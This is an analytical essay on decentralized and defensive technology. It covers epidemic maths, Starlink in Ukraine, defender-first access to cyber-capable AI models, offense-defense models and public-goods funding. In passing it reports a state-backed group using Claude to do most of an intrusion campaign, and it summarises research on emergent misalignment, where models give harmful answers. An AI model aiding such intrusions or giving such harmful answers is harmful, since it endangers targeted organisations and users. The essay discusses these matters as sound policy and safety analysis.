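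Slowing an epidemic depends mostly on the combined efforts of many people. In Buterin's story of the 2042 pandemic, 60 percent of people follow a simple protocol of masks and staying home, and the outbreak is over in two months. He gives no other figures, so the ones that follow are invented. Suppose each case would normally lead to 3 new ones, and air filters cut that by 40 percent, to 1.8. If 60 percent of people take steps that cut their own spread by 80 percent, average spread falls by another 48 percent, since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Each case then leads to about 0.94 new ones (1.8 × 0.52), so the outbreak shrinks even though 40 percent of people have done nothing and nobody has given an order.

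| Share of people taking steps | New cases per case | Cases in the tenth round, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | about 357,000 |
| 50 percent | 1.08 | about 2,160 |
| 60 percent | 0.94 | about 516 |
| 80 percent | 0.65 | about 13 |

The table shows that this defense fails very differently from a chain of 1,000 sites. At 50 percent the outbreak still grows, because the turning point is about 56 percent, but slowly enough that doctors have time to respond. Each additional person who wears a mask helps a little, whatever the others do.

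Buterin's ending is harder to reach than his story suggests. If each round of infection takes five days and each case leads to 0.94 new ones, 1,000 cases per round would fall only to about 450 after two months. To get down to one case in that time, each case could lead to at most about 0.56 new ones. With 60 percent of people taking part, the filters would have to cut spread by about 64 percent instead of 40. Buterin describes the filtering as heavy, so he may have had a reduction of about this size in mind.

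The calculation also assumes that people mix evenly. In a district where nobody follows the protocol, each case would still lead to 1.8 more, and the disease would keep spreading to neighboring districts. A government could try to force people there to comply, but Buterin thinks compulsion during Covid did lasting political damage.

Some jobs in the story are best-shot cases, where one good team is enough. Somebody has to identify the virus's genetic sequence, write the update that lets pocket testers recognize it, and design the vaccine. These teams don't become protectors, because they publish their work and can't take it back.

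### One company's satellites

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is an awkward case for Buterin, who praised it in 2023 as resilient infrastructure. Someone with a dish and a battery can get online even where bombs have destroyed telephone masts and cut cables. SpaceX turned the service on in Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on it for communications and for flying drones.

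It therefore also depended on Musk. In September 2022 he refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography originally said that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this.

In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious case, citing unnamed people familiar with the order. They said that in late September 2022 Musk told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled, though Ukraine later retook the town. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate. The evidence for this order is weaker than for the Crimea refusal, which Musk confirmed himself.

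Other episodes in 2025 showed that a single provider can fail in many ways. In February, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing for a minerals deal, which Musk denied. In March, he wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned the service off, then promised that he never would. In July, a software fault took the network down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and a Ukrainian commander said the outage had affected the whole front.

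Central control has helped Ukraine too. In February 2026 SpaceX began accepting only registered terminals in Ukraine, which cut off many that Russian forces had been using. A network without a central operator could not have cut them off this way.

Satellite internet is close to a best-shot case, because very few organizations can launch thousands of satellites. In 2025 European officials considered OneWeb, a network owned by the French company Eutelsat, as a possible substitute for Starlink. It had roughly 650 satellites to Starlink's several thousand, and far too little capacity to replace it. Ukraine was still much better off with Starlink than without it, even though Elon Musk could switch it off. A second network of similar size would protect Ukraine from his decisions better than any promise he could make.

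### Giving defenders the strongest AI first

Software security is partly a best-shot task, because one person who finds and reports a flaw helps everyone who runs the program. It is also a weakest-link task, because each organization has to install the repair itself, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't. A company whose AI model is exceptionally good at finding flaws can therefore greatly improve everyone's security, and it has to decide who else may use the model.

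Differential access, a 2025 plan to give cyber defenders better AI than attackers get, offers three options. Under "promote access," for lower-risk capabilities, the developer releases the tool widely or openly and may pay defenders to adopt it. Under "manage access," for medium and higher risks, the developer checks who users are and controls what each may do. Under "deny by default," for the most dangerous capabilities, only a few carefully vetted defenders get access, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments. Stricter options keep out more attackers but also exclude small organizations, which often have the weakest security.

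Anthropic restricted access tightly at first. In April 2026 it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it judged the model better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage. The flaws Mythos Preview had already found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it.

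In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier, a prominent writer on security, called it simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complained that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. He offered no measurements of his own. In a narrow test by Anthropic, which started from known crashes in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web programs, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, against two for the company's previous best model. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) points out that the test left out Firefox's other protections and that nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it. Better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps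 in cyber ability since its testing began.

In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. For most of them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack could affect over 100 million people. In August it began to offer some of the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run a newer version of Mythos in the background and give the customer only a suggested patch or a security alert, so the customer can't ask the model for an attack.

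By October Anthropic had moved to something like managed access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers. The first covers defensive work and is open to applications from security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The second allows authorized attacks on systems to test them, and only organizations can apply. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight systems. The existing Glasswing partners move into this tier.

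OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under OpenAI's safety rules. Paying customers get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to expand access and loosen the restrictions for defenders through its Daybreak program.

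### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Anthropic's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month, according to a May progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. According to CNA, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, and reviewers have so far rated more than 33,000 of the total as serious.

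Repairs have lagged far behind. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches have been released, about one for every fourteen flaws. The partners' figures come from only 33 organizations, so the totals are probably too low, but that doesn't improve the ratio.

The record is worse for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 5,276 distinct, confirmed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger for November. Maintainers had fixed 217 of them and had reports of another 4,866 waiting. Some fixes may be missing from the ledger, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

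The reports take work to check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, received 45 reports and had analyzed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Mythos also overrates the severity of flaws. Help Net Security describes a set of 27 published flaws in which the model rated eight as critical, and outside reviewers agreed about one.

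So a central provider with a powerful tool sped up the best-shot half of the job, but the other half still depends on thousands of separate people. Anthropic has responded by giving money and credits to open-source groups and offering a scanner that maintainers can run when they choose. Garrity thinks this shifts the work of sorting real flaws from false ones onto the volunteers the project promised to help. But it also gives them back control of their own queue, which Buterin would probably prefer.

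### Four to seven months

Restricted access gives defenders a head start that lasts until attackers get a comparable model that nobody can restrict. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

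On the institute's 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The institute also ran longer tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network by itself. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls in one lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

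Four to seven months is enough only if everything goes well. An admitted company might find a flaw on the first day, and the software's maintainers might repair it in two weeks, the average for serious flaws in Anthropic's May report. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for organizations to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. At that pace, the typical organization would have patched the flaw by about day 101, a few weeks before the four-month mark.

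Some repairs take much longer than the median, however. Microsoft's figures, in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, range from about two weeks for Windows workstations to more than ten weeks for Linux servers, while network appliances can go unpatched for over a year. Maintainers haven't yet written repairs for most of Anthropic's open-source findings, so this timetable hasn't started for them.

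Publishing a repair also starts a second race, because it tells attackers where to look. The security company Rapid7 found that attackers began exploiting the serious flaws it tracked an average of three days after disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). That average covers the 43 newly exploited flaws Rapid7 followed in one quarter, and attackers never use the great majority of flaws. Still, an organization that takes 87 days to fix one of those 43 will usually be too late, no matter who has the best AI.

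Attackers haven't yet made much use of these tools. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Restricted access may be part of the reason, or criminals may be doing well enough with older methods.

The estimate of four to seven months may not hold for the newest models either. It implies that an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, but the institute warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight developers would match the jump that Mythos represented. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later British and American test in which the newer Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models at offensive tasks. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other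 companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Both forecasts imply that the central provider's position is temporary.

### Who counts as a defender?

During the head start, though, a company decides who is worth defending. All eleven partners Anthropic named in April are headquartered in the United States. In June the EU's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating the terms of its access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. A hospital in a country that Washington distrusts has little hope of joining the top tier, because Anthropic vets its members together with the US government. Anthropic's April announcement also called the arrival of such powerful hacking abilities another reason America and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Someone who shares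 Buterin's view that the center is often the source of risk would have reason to worry that a powerful company and a powerful government are making these choices together.

The usual reply is that somebody has to choose who gets access. If the model can break into most of the world's software, releasing it to everyone at once would give it to criminals before anyone has fixed the vulnerabilities. Anthropic has also stopped picking partners privately and now publishes the conditions for applying, and individual researchers can qualify. That is an improvement, although applicants it rejects have no independent body to appeal to.

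A better reply is that many of Glasswing's benefits also reach people who aren't members. When an admitted company repairs a flaw in Linux, the repair is free to everyone who runs Linux, including people Anthropic would never admit. Nobody can withdraw a patch once it is published, whereas Musk can cut off a Starlink connection in the middle of a battle. A central provider has much less power over people if it hands over finished, copyable protection than if it must keep serving them every day.

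It doesn't remove the problem entirely. New flaws keep appearing, so defenders outside the list will need the next patch too, and they can't direct the search toward software that only they use. The project began with the systems that American companies know best, and a payroll program used by small towns in Bolivia is unlikely to be a priority.

Anthropic partly conceded this in its April announcement, which suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. Six months later, Anthropic itself still decided who was admitted.

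## Does spreading a technology help defenders or attackers more?

Suppose Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April 2026 for anyone to download. Hospitals and volunteer programmers could have used it to find flaws in their software, but criminals could have used it to find those flaws too. Someone who reads the "d" mainly as "decentralized" might welcome the release because no company would choose whom to protect. Someone who reads it as "defensive" or "differential" would first want to know whether defenders would gain more than attackers. Buterin also needs to know this, because he wants to disperse power and expects defenses to keep pace with attacks.

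### Ten flaws in one program

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models land invasions and software attacks in which both sides keep spending more. In these models, growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. This differs from the fixed ratio that political scientists often used to describe the offense-defense balance, under which an attacker who must spend three dollars to overcome one dollar of defense must spend six to overcome two.

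In the invasion model, a small army can't cover a long border, so the attacker concentrates its troops at one point and breaks through. If both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of France in 1940, which had not extended the fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. The Germans took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, the French might have done better.

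In software, the gap is a flaw that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. This example uses invented numbers but follows the logic of their model. A program has 10 flaws, and each side finds each flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the chance that this happens for at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10. The last column shows the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw against a company that never installs repairs, where every flaw the attacker finds will work.

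| Chance that each side finds each flaw | Attacker has a working flaw, repairs installed at once | Attacker has a working flaw, repairs never installed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the defender's work hardly hinders the attacker. The security researcher Eric Rescorla made this point in 2005, when he questioned whether looking for flaws was worth the effort. The danger is greatest when each side finds half of the flaws. When each side finds 99 percent, the defender also knows about nearly every flaw the attacker finds, so few are left to exploit.

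A head start helps in the middle of this range. If the defender finds 90 percent of the flaws and the attacker only 50 percent, the attacker's chance of holding a working flaw drops from 94 to 40 percent. This is the argument for giving defenders restricted access first. But the program is safer still when both sides find 99 percent, so if the tools become good enough, sharing them equally protects people better than a modest lead does. However, the tools may have to pass through the dangerous middle of the range before they become that good.

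### When nobody installs the repair

The middle column assumes that programmers fix a flaw as soon as a defender finds it, and that everyone installs the fix immediately. Many organizations fall far short of this. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

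Murphy and Stone call the companies that lag behind "trailing-edge organizations". They think many have survived so far because skilled attackers are scarce and have more profitable targets. AI reduces the skilled labor an attack requires, so a company that was never worth a week of a criminal's time may soon be worth attacking if it takes only a few minutes of computing. The last column of the table describes such a company better than the middle one. Better tools for everyone would make a small dental practice less safe, even though they would make Google safer.

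Fast repairs can also discourage attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models security as a game in which the defender commits to a level of spending and the attacker then decides how hard to search for flaws. An attacker may not bother to look for a flaw that the defender is likely to find first or to repair soon after a break-in. Suppose a flaw costs $100,000 to find and earns the attacker $10,000 a day until it is repaired. If the repair takes 87 days, the attacker earns $870,000. If it takes three days, the attacker earns $30,000, which doesn't cover the cost of the search.

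Garfinkel and Dafoe made two other assumptions that matter for AI. They assumed that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, but programmers are now writing new code very quickly with AI. They also assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, where both run the same tool and it always finds the same flaws, the attacker never finds one that the defender has missed. This is an argument for spreading such tools widely.

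Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if everyone had a perfect, open-source bug finder, every developer would run it before publishing any code, and software would probably end up without bugs. Fixing bugs before publication also avoids the problem of slow updates, since customers have no patches to install. But this would do little for the old software that trailing-edge organizations already run.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side the balance favors isn't very useful, because the goal is to push it toward defense either way. That is good advice for someone deciding what to fund, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to publish a tool that both sides will use.

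### Contests that defenders may never win

In these models, growing investment benefits defenders because they can eventually cover everything that needs covering, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation. A program has a finite number of flaws, and a border has a finite length. It also matters that defenders can hold any point they cover fully, and that holding every point prevents the harm.

Missile defense probably fails the saturation test. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping its target. If the attacker launches 10 missiles, 3 get through on average. If it launches 100, 30 get through, so the defender suffers ten times the damage despite spending ten times as much. A solid wall of interceptors would solve the problem, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might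 do better, since they can hover and coordinate, but they consider this far from certain.

They left attacks with pathogens to future work, and biology is the field that worries critics of d/acc most. Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, gave a reason to expect it to differ from software. Programmers can rewrite the code when a machine finds a flaw in another machine, but nobody can rewrite everyone's genes when it finds a weakness in the human body, so doctors have to work indirectly through vaccines and the immune system. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly argues that even a very capable AI model for predicting the behavior of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. If so, giving defenders the best model wouldn't be enough.

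Wiblin then qualified his argument, because clean air protects people against many diseases without changing their bodies. The number of possible pathogens is enormous, but a government could put air filters in every classroom and office. Saturation may therefore be possible in biology if defenders focus on buildings instead of individual diseases, though this would help only against diseases that spread mainly through indoor air.

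### Vulnerable worlds and recipes for ruin

All these models describe a contest that lasts long enough for the defender to catch up. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers technologies that would not leave the defender that much time. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Bostrom thinks people may have avoided drawing one by luck, and they cannot undo an invention once they have made it.

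Bostrom's best-known example is the atomic bomb. It turned out to need materials that only large facilities can produce, but physicists could not have known this before they did the work. Bostrom doubts that civilization could have survived in its present form if an ordinary person could have made a bomb at home. If only one in ten million of the world's roughly 8 billion people wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about 800 of them, and police who stopped 99 percent would still miss eight.

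Bostrom's main remedies are much stronger global government and policing that can stop attacks before they happen. Buterin takes his extreme case of centralized defense, the surveillance tag, from Bostrom's essay.

Nielsen argues that d/acc doesn't deal with "recipes for ruin", his term for black balls that anyone could make. When acid rain or the thinning ozone layer became a serious threat, people responded with treaties, taxes and inventions, and they worked harder on worse threats. Nielsen calls this a governance feedback loop, and he supports d/acc as a way to strengthen it. But people need time to respond after the first harm, and a recipe for ruin might not allow any.

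He therefore called d/acc "very sensible" if no such recipes exist, but only a good start if they do. Nobody knows whether they do. His solution, staying ignorant of them, is also hard to put into practice, because researchers would need a rough idea of where a recipe lies to avoid it. Decentralization makes this especially difficult, since one independent laboratory that disagreed could reveal a recipe to everyone.

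Barnett and Scher reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anything so cheap exists. They expect powerful AI to reach terrorists eventually if governments regulate it lightly. Because the threat of retaliation would do little to deter attackers who expect to die, defenses would then have to work in every field where someone could cause mass harm, which they call "a very strong requirement". They concede that d/acc may avoid some risks, and suggest that strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials and equipment would improve it, though this would require much more government involvement.

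Buterin had already answered a version of this objection in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Wiblin raised an argument by the computer scientist Wei Dai, who expected AI to advance many fields of research at once and thought that a single one favoring attack could be enough for disaster. Buterin replied that one such field "by itself isn't a failure condition", because fields that favor defense can compensate. He said that cannons made castles much less useful, yet it isn't clear that war as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago. He thought the world might end up reasonably safe but was less confident about how it would get there, and he was open to slowing down particular fields.

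His reply is right about attacks that have to get past several obstacles. A terrorist trying to start an epidemic would need materials, laboratory skill and a disease that still spreads in buildings with clean air. If each obstacle independently stopped 90 percent of attempts, only one in a thousand would get past all three, even if designing the disease had become easy. Every route to a catastrophe therefore needs only one obstacle that nearly always holds, or several that hold fairly well, so Barnett and Scher ask for too much when they say that defense must succeed in every field. The supply controls they suggest would be one such obstacle.

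Buterin's comparison with cannons is weaker. Europeans lost many castles but had centuries to adapt, and nobody could adapt after a disaster that ended civilization. By definition, ignorance is the only obstacle to using a recipe for ruin, so strength in other fields can't compensate for such a recipe.

### What open-weight models have done so far

Open-weight AI models are the best current test of what happens when a powerful general tool spreads. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that open release lowers the barrier for both attackers and defenders, and that the same system may favor attack in one use and defense in another. They also think attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

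The clearest harm from openly released AI models involves child sexual abuse imagery, where open release gives victims no matching defense. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that removes such material online, confirmed 1,286 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. Its analysts said offenders appeared to be adapting freely available models.

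The evidence on hacking is less one-sided. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to write commands for searching infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. But in November Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious campaign that used Anthropic's own closed model, Claude. Anthropic said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had targeted about 30 organizations, broken into a few, and used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work.

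Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed the accounts because the model ran on a service it could monitor. Nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer in that way, so published cases probably understate the misuse of open-weight models more than that of closed ones.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use the internet and leading AI models, and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times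 as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

AI helped beginners much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that they beat experts without AI on three of four tests. AI seems to have given beginners knowledge faster than practical skill. That gap is reassuring, but the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

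Most of the models in these studies were closed, so the results apply to open-weight models only as those catch up. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to train a version to be as dangerous as possible. According to its *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), this version was less capable than the company's closed model o3, and at most slightly better at biology than open-weight models already available. OpenAI took this as support for releasing the model. But if each developer has to show only that its model adds little to the risk from those already available, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

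Defenders and independent researchers have gained as well. In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defense research agency DARPA, with systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The teams agreed to publish their systems as open source so that any software maintainer can use them. Many of the systems relied on closed commercial models, so defenders can share a useful tool without sharing the model behind it.

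Some safety research requires direct access to a model's parameters, which outsiders don't have when a closed model only accepts questions and returns text. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied why a model trained to give bad advice on one narrow subject, such as medicine, may begin giving harmful answers on unrelated ones. It reproduced the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary computer. In related work, the same researchers found a pattern inside a model that accompanied the harmful answers, and removing it reduced them.

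The most hopeful result for open release comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper written partly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes a model whose training data had been stripped of texts about dangerous biology. The model was about as good at other subjects, and it resisted up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training on the missing material, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. It could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a question, but the result suggests that developers may be able to share a general model without sharing dangerous knowledge along with it.

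### Which tools can spread safely

Spreading air filters and masks clearly helps defenders more than attackers. A blueprint for a good filter can go to every country, including hostile ones, and each filter built from it makes an epidemic a little harder to start.

Verified code is similar. Programmers write a precise description of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code always does it. An attacker can read both the program and the proof and still find no way around them, provided the description is right and the hardware works as expected. Writing these proofs has taken a lot of labor. In 2009 an Australian team finished one for seL4, the central part of an operating system. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof was about 200,000. Buterin hopes that AI will write such proofs. That would be among the safest uses of AI to spread, since a computer can check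 a finished proof and nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

Tools that find software flaws are harder to classify as helping defenders or attackers. A finished repair is safe to publish if people install it quickly, but the tool that found the flaw helps whichever side uses it first. Such a tool is safer to share when it also repairs the flaws it finds, as DARPA's contestants had to, and when developers can run it before they release their code. Sharing is riskiest while old software is full of flaws and its owners are slow to update. That risk justifies delaying the release of these tools but not banning them permanently.

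Tools that help someone design or produce a dangerous pathogen shouldn't spread freely, because there is no way to distribute a fix to the world's whole population. This is a problem for a hope Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, that every village might one day have a "bio printer" able to make vaccines. Instructions for a single vaccine can be shared with everyone, but a machine flexible enough to make a vaccine for next year's unknown virus may also be able to make a dangerous pathogen.

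A printer could refuse dangerous designs, much as some companies that make DNA to order already screen requests. Barnett and Scher think such monitoring could reduce some biological risks at small cost. Someone would have to decide which designs the printers refuse and keep part of the list secret, because attackers could use a complete public list to learn what to look for.

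## Does democratic control slow the safer technologies?

Whoever writes a bio printer's list of forbidden designs is judging which uses of a technology are harmful. If the "d" means "democratic", in the sense of collective decision, that judgment belongs to the public. If it means "differential", the judgment has to be correct and early enough to change the order in which technologies arrive. The two readings conflict if voters tend to delay the safer technologies. Buterin once helped a community judge harm for itself, on a small scale, and the experience discouraged him.

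### Paying to take money away

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) sets out the formula that Gitcoin later used for its grants. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100. Donors gave $100 in both cases, so a matching pool has to supply the other $9,900 in the first.

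The formula is meant to overcome free riding. Suppose each dollar spent on cleaning a town's air is worth 5 cents to each of 100 residents. The dollar does $5 of good, but no resident would spend a dollar to gain 5 cents. Under the formula, once all 100 are giving $1, an extra cent from any of them brings in about another dollar. That dollar is worth 5 cents to the person who gave the cent, so it makes sense to give more. Buterin and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, every project ends up with the right amount of money. They also describe a version that scales down the match to fit a limited budget.

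They noticed that a public good for some people may be a public bad for others, and gave the financing of hate speech as an example. This problem arose in Gitcoin's fourth round, when Antiprosynthesis, a combative Ethereum supporter on Twitter, received $13,813. In his review of the round, available on HackerNoon as *Here are the results of Round 4 of Gitcoin Grants quadratic funding*, Buterin asked whether this kind of tweeting was a public good or a public bad.

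He worked out a remedy in a forum post, *Negative votes in quadratic funding*. A contribution against a project subtracts its square root instead of adding it. If 100 people give $1 for a project and 20 give $1 against it, the project gets (100 − 20)², or $6,400, so the opponents spend $20 to remove $3,600. If the opponents outweigh the supporters, the project gets nothing. The other projects share whatever it loses.

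Buterin argued for the change partly because it would be fairer to critics. In a related voting system with five candidates, a voter who can't vote against one of them has to support the other four instead, which costs four times as much for the same effect. People replying to the post worried more about psychology. One pointed out that bad news affects people more than good news, and warned that negative votes could build into something like a witch hunt.

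Gitcoin (2020) opened its fifth grants round on March 23 and allowed negative votes only on media and community projects, which had $50,000 of the $250,000 pool. In HackerNoon's *Reviewing the Gitcoin Grants Round 5* (2020), Buterin reports that very few people voted against anything and that the effect on the results was negligible. He adds that some opponents of negative voting disliked it so much that they gave money to every project that had received a negative vote. Gitcoin says on its archive page for the round that negative voting "didn't fare well".

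This episode is part of the reason Buterin thinks groups judge harm badly. Differential development requires such judgments, because someone has to decide which lines of research are dangerous.

The experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. It covered one round and a fifth of the money, and hardly anyone took part. It showed that donors in a small community disliked punishing their colleagues in public, not that they would have punished the wrong ones. Many opponents told Buterin they would mind less if nobody could see that a project had received a negative vote. Nielsen compared negative votes to short selling, in which investors profit when a share price falls. He agreed that people tend to hate those who take things away, but doubted that this attitude is inevitable, since short sellers are the heroes of Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*.

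In 2020 Buterin still thought there would have to be some way to filter out bad projects. After the next round, in *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, he listed as an unsolved problem that money could go to a project that part of the community considers very harmful.

The sixth round also suggests that groups can struggle with positive judgments. In its category for projects supporting Black communities, one established group, Black Girls CODE, received more than 80 percent of the matching money. Buterin guessed that donors already knew it from earlier rounds and knew little about the others. A crowd choosing among pandemic defenses might also favor familiar names, but a differential plan depends on backing some defenses before most people have heard of them.

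### What Swiss voters decided

Switzerland, Buterin's model of a well-defended democracy, lets its citizens vote on particular technologies. In November 2005 they voted on a five-year ban on growing genetically modified plants and keeping genetically modified animals on Swiss farms. According to Hirter (2005), the farmers' union had launched the proposal with environmental groups, consumer groups and the Greens. According to the official voting booklet, the Bundesrat's *Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (2005), the government and parliament opposed it because existing law already protected people, animals and the environment.

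Switzerland's federal government certified 1,125,835 votes for the ban and 896,482 against, with a majority in favor in every canton (Bundesrat 2006). Hirter and Linder put turnout at 42.3 percent in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, so fewer than a quarter of eligible voters voted for the ban.

The vote itself probably delayed very little. The Swiss business federation economiesuisse regretted the result, but its press release *Auftrag für mehr Forschung und liberale Öffnungszeiten* (2005) called the five-year ban irrelevant in practice. Approval rules were already so strict that commercial growing was hardly possible in that period.

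The extensions matter more. Parliament has renewed the ban several times, most recently until the end of 2030, so a five-year pause will have lasted 25 years. In 2012 a national research program reported finding no harm to health or the environment from genetically modified plants, though it expected Swiss farmers to gain little from the crops then available. Parliament extended the ban again within a year.

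Some of the delayed crops could reduce other risks. Swiss researchers have tested potatoes with added genes from wild relatives that resist late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine. Farmers normally control blight by spraying fungicide repeatedly, but similar potatoes in Dutch trials needed over 80 percent less. The ban allows field trials but not commercial planting.

Swiss voters aren't hostile to genetic engineering in general. In 1998 two thirds of them rejected a proposal to ban research on genetically modified animals and patents on modified organisms. Scientists and drug companies had strongly opposed the proposal. People could see how medical research might help them, but modified maize offered shoppers very little. If that explains why they treated the two differently, voters weighed benefits much as a differential plan requires, though with less information than an expert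 would have.

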